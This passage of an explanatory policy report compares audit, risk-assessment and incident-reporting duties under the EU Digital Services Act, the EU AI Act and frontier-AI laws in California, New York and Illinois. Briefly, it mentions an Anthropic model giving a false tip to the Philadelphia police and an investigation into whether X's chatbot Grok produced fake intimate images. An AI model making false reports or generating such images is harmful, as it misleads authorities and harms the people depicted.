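An auditor whose opinion is not positive must add recommendations (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The company must also do a new risk assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. TikTok withdrew its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU after it overlooked this step (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025).

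Under the DSA, a platform that removes a user's post must tell the user why and handle any complaint free of charge. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an out-of-court body, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins.

### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that most services failed overall in both of the first two rounds of audits, even though auditors were satisfied with most of what they checked. KPMG is one of the auditors.

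| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 of the 19 reports in 2024 (95%) as negative. That count combined adverse opinions, which find a service non-compliant, with qualified ones, which find it compliant apart from stated failings. The two counts probably differ because two services received no overall opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every audit that year except Wikipedia's contained some negative conclusion.

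One negative finding can be enough to make the overall opinion negative. A service with 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, would have about a 5% chance of receiving no negative opinions. A service with one late notice can therefore receive the same overall opinion as a service that neglects most of its duties.

The results for particular duties are more useful. In 2025, auditors assessing risk mitigation gave 30% of services a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments, and 9% a negative opinion. They reached no conclusion on 17%.

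The worst results concerned redress. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell that person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative audit opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. The share of negative opinions on how platforms told people the outcome of their complaints also rose, from 15% to 24%.

The fall in negative opinions across all obligations, from 11% to 6%, may overstate the improvement. KPMG's percentages for individual obligations exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so the average improves without any repairs when a platform moves from a negative opinion to no opinion, as X did on its most important duties.

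### How platforms responded

In 2024 FTI Consulting found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its data but could not produce it. FTI was the only auditor that year to give a negative opinion on risk assessment or mitigation.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating the same questions and might reach a different conclusion. X then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

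BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group's stated reason for withholding such opinions is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on risk assessment and mitigation for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

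The Commission has since acted against the owners of all four. It fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of its feed drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

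On December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four yearly assessments. TikTok and Meta can still contest these findings. Even so, the auditors had said nothing about some of the services that most needed an outside opinion.

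Even when an auditor reports a problem, the company may ignore it for years. FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but only a regulator or court can compel the company to act.

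Some results did improve between the two rounds. For instance, 13% to 25% of opinions on the transparency of recommender systems were negative in the first round, depending on the obligation, and none were in the second. Platforms probably find it easier to rewrite an explanation of their algorithm than to change what it recommends.

Many of the audits focused on paperwork. For example, auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, instead of deciding whether a particular feature should have had one. The auditors also lacked agreed benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on a rule about labelling commercial posts and found that all eight platforms passed, although their auditors seemed to interpret the rule differently.

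Companies can choose how they describe a risk in their assessments. X acknowledged in 2026 that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had produced such images. Google's assessment was more thorough, adding the risks of people turning to AI while thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

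ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) reviewed the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that in their current form they were unlikely to make platforms meaningfully accountable. That seems right for the documents alone, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and the assessments give it a record of which risks the company knew about and when.

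### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The DSA covers the risks that large platforms create, whether or not AI is involved. The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use and can apply to companies of any size. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit among the law's "high-risk" uses. A hiring tool like pymetrics' would count as high-risk, and a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check probably would too.

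The company that provides such a system has five main duties:

- Risk management: identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. This continues for as long as the system is in use.
- Quality management: keep written procedures for design, data, testing and responsibility.
- Conformity assessment: check before sale that the system meets the act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, logs, accuracy and human oversight.
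- Monitoring: collect and analyse evidence of how the system performs after sale.
- Incident reporting: tell the authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths and the most widespread harms.

For most of the listed uses, including hiring and welfare, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly check some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. A provider's own assessment is less independent than a good internal audit because the people who built the system may also check it.

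If a system fails its assessment, the provider may not sell it until it meets the requirements, which is a more direct consequence than a bad result has under New York City's Local Law 144. If the provider discovers a breach after the sale, it must correct, withdraw or recall the system. But these consequences depend on the provider admitting the failure or an authority finding it.

Some organisations that use these systems have to assess them too. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the original act, explains that public authorities must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The same applies to organisations that use one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation, and anyone who suspects a breach of the act can complain to an authority.

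Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, postponed them when it came into force in July 2026, just before the first were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

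Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to industrial machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they find otherwise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, which covers quality management and helps a company organise its work. The other standards on high-risk systems are still unfinished.

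Without standards, providers might have spent heavily on checks that the authorities later rejected. The delay leaves applicants and claimants without the act's protections for another 16 months, though laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. Providers of the most capable models must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including with adversarial tests.

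The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act does not require a yearly independent audit of these models. An evaluation by the Commission could be more effective than an audit, because the provider neither chooses nor pays the evaluators, and the Commission can act on what they find. But a yearly audit happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while the Commission has to decide that a model is worth evaluating.

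The Commission has not yet asked for official standards for general-purpose models. It directs companies to a code of practice instead, which can help them comply but gives them no presumption of conformity.

### Three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common core. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The institute considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

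California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not require an independent audit. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law has companies design the safeguards and disclose their evidence because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then check what they say.

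New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic, for example, told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip nine days after discovering it. A report that late would meet California's deadline but miss New York's, although the tip was probably too minor to count under either law.

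The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the DSA, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it adds a yearly independent audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the auditors' task as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and complies with the law. The auditors need access to the company's internal systems to do this. SB 315 also regulates how companies keep and publish the audit results.

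The advocacy group's account mentions no duty to withdraw a model or delay a release after a bad audit. The consequences then depend largely on how customers, investors and the state react to what the company publishes. The audit criteria may also be weak, since each company writes its own framework. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine could fail, while a rival that promises three and runs all three passes.

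According to Transparency Coalition, California passed two further laws in 2026 about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for outside verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered people from offering AI audits. In Virginia, legislators asked a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme. These measures could keep out the least qualified auditors, but registration alone does not make an auditor independent of the company that pays for the work.

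### Proposals for the whole country

Members of Congress have proposed similar federal duties. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September 2026. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The same month, Anthropic proposed placing evaluators inside frontier companies, an arrangement that could begin without waiting for Congress.

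A separate draft bill from a House Republican and a House Democrat would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on AI model development. If that ban covered SB 315, a duty to disclose could replace the country's only mandatory annual audit of frontier developers.

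The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. The body's funding role would resemble that of the common fund Koivula and Tlaie proposed.

The main reasons for outside assessment are independence and expertise. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in people who notice different risks. If the law required an assessment, a company could not cancel it when it expected a bad result, as it could under a voluntary scheme.

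One objection to requiring audits is that the cost is a heavier burden for smaller companies. A $10 million audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Legislators can limit this problem by exempting smaller developers, as New York does, but then a small company with a dangerous model may escape the rules.

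Immature standards are harder to deal with. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want, that how people will use a system is hard to predict, and that experts disagree about the main risks. In Europe, immature standards have already led auditors to fall back on paperwork under the DSA and caused a long delay to the AI Act. But waiting for complete standards would also postpone checks that auditors can already do, such as confirming that a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

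A favourable audit could also protect a company against claims from people it has harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company sued over a harmful chatbot might use a clean audit to argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if the auditor had tested only whether the chatbot would help with weapons. A law that gave every audited company immunity would make this worse by giving companies a reason to look for the least demanding auditor.

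Another draft from a House Democrat takes the opposite approach and would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. An audit requirement and a right to sue can work together if a clean audit report does not decide the lawsuit, because the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to fix the problems an auditor finds.

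### The laws compared

The table shows the main duties under each law. A dash means that the duty is not among them.

| Law | Assess | Mitigate | Audit | Monitor | Report | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, largest platforms and search engines | Yearly, and before critical new features | Yes | Yearly, independent | Compliance staff check that the company meets its duties | Published assessments, audits and responses | Complaints to the platform; out-of-court disputes |
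| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider; also some users of the system | Yes | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | After sale | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Explanation of certain decisions; complaints to an authority |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, with adversarial tests | Yes | No yearly audit; the Commission can evaluate | Tracking of serious incidents | Serious incidents | Complaints to an authority |
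| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Under the company's own framework | — | Yearly review of the framework | Critical incidents within 15 days | — |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risks | Under the company's own framework | — | Yearly review of the framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours | — |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risks | Under the company's own framework | Yearly, independent, from 2028 | Yearly update of the framework | Safety incidents | — |
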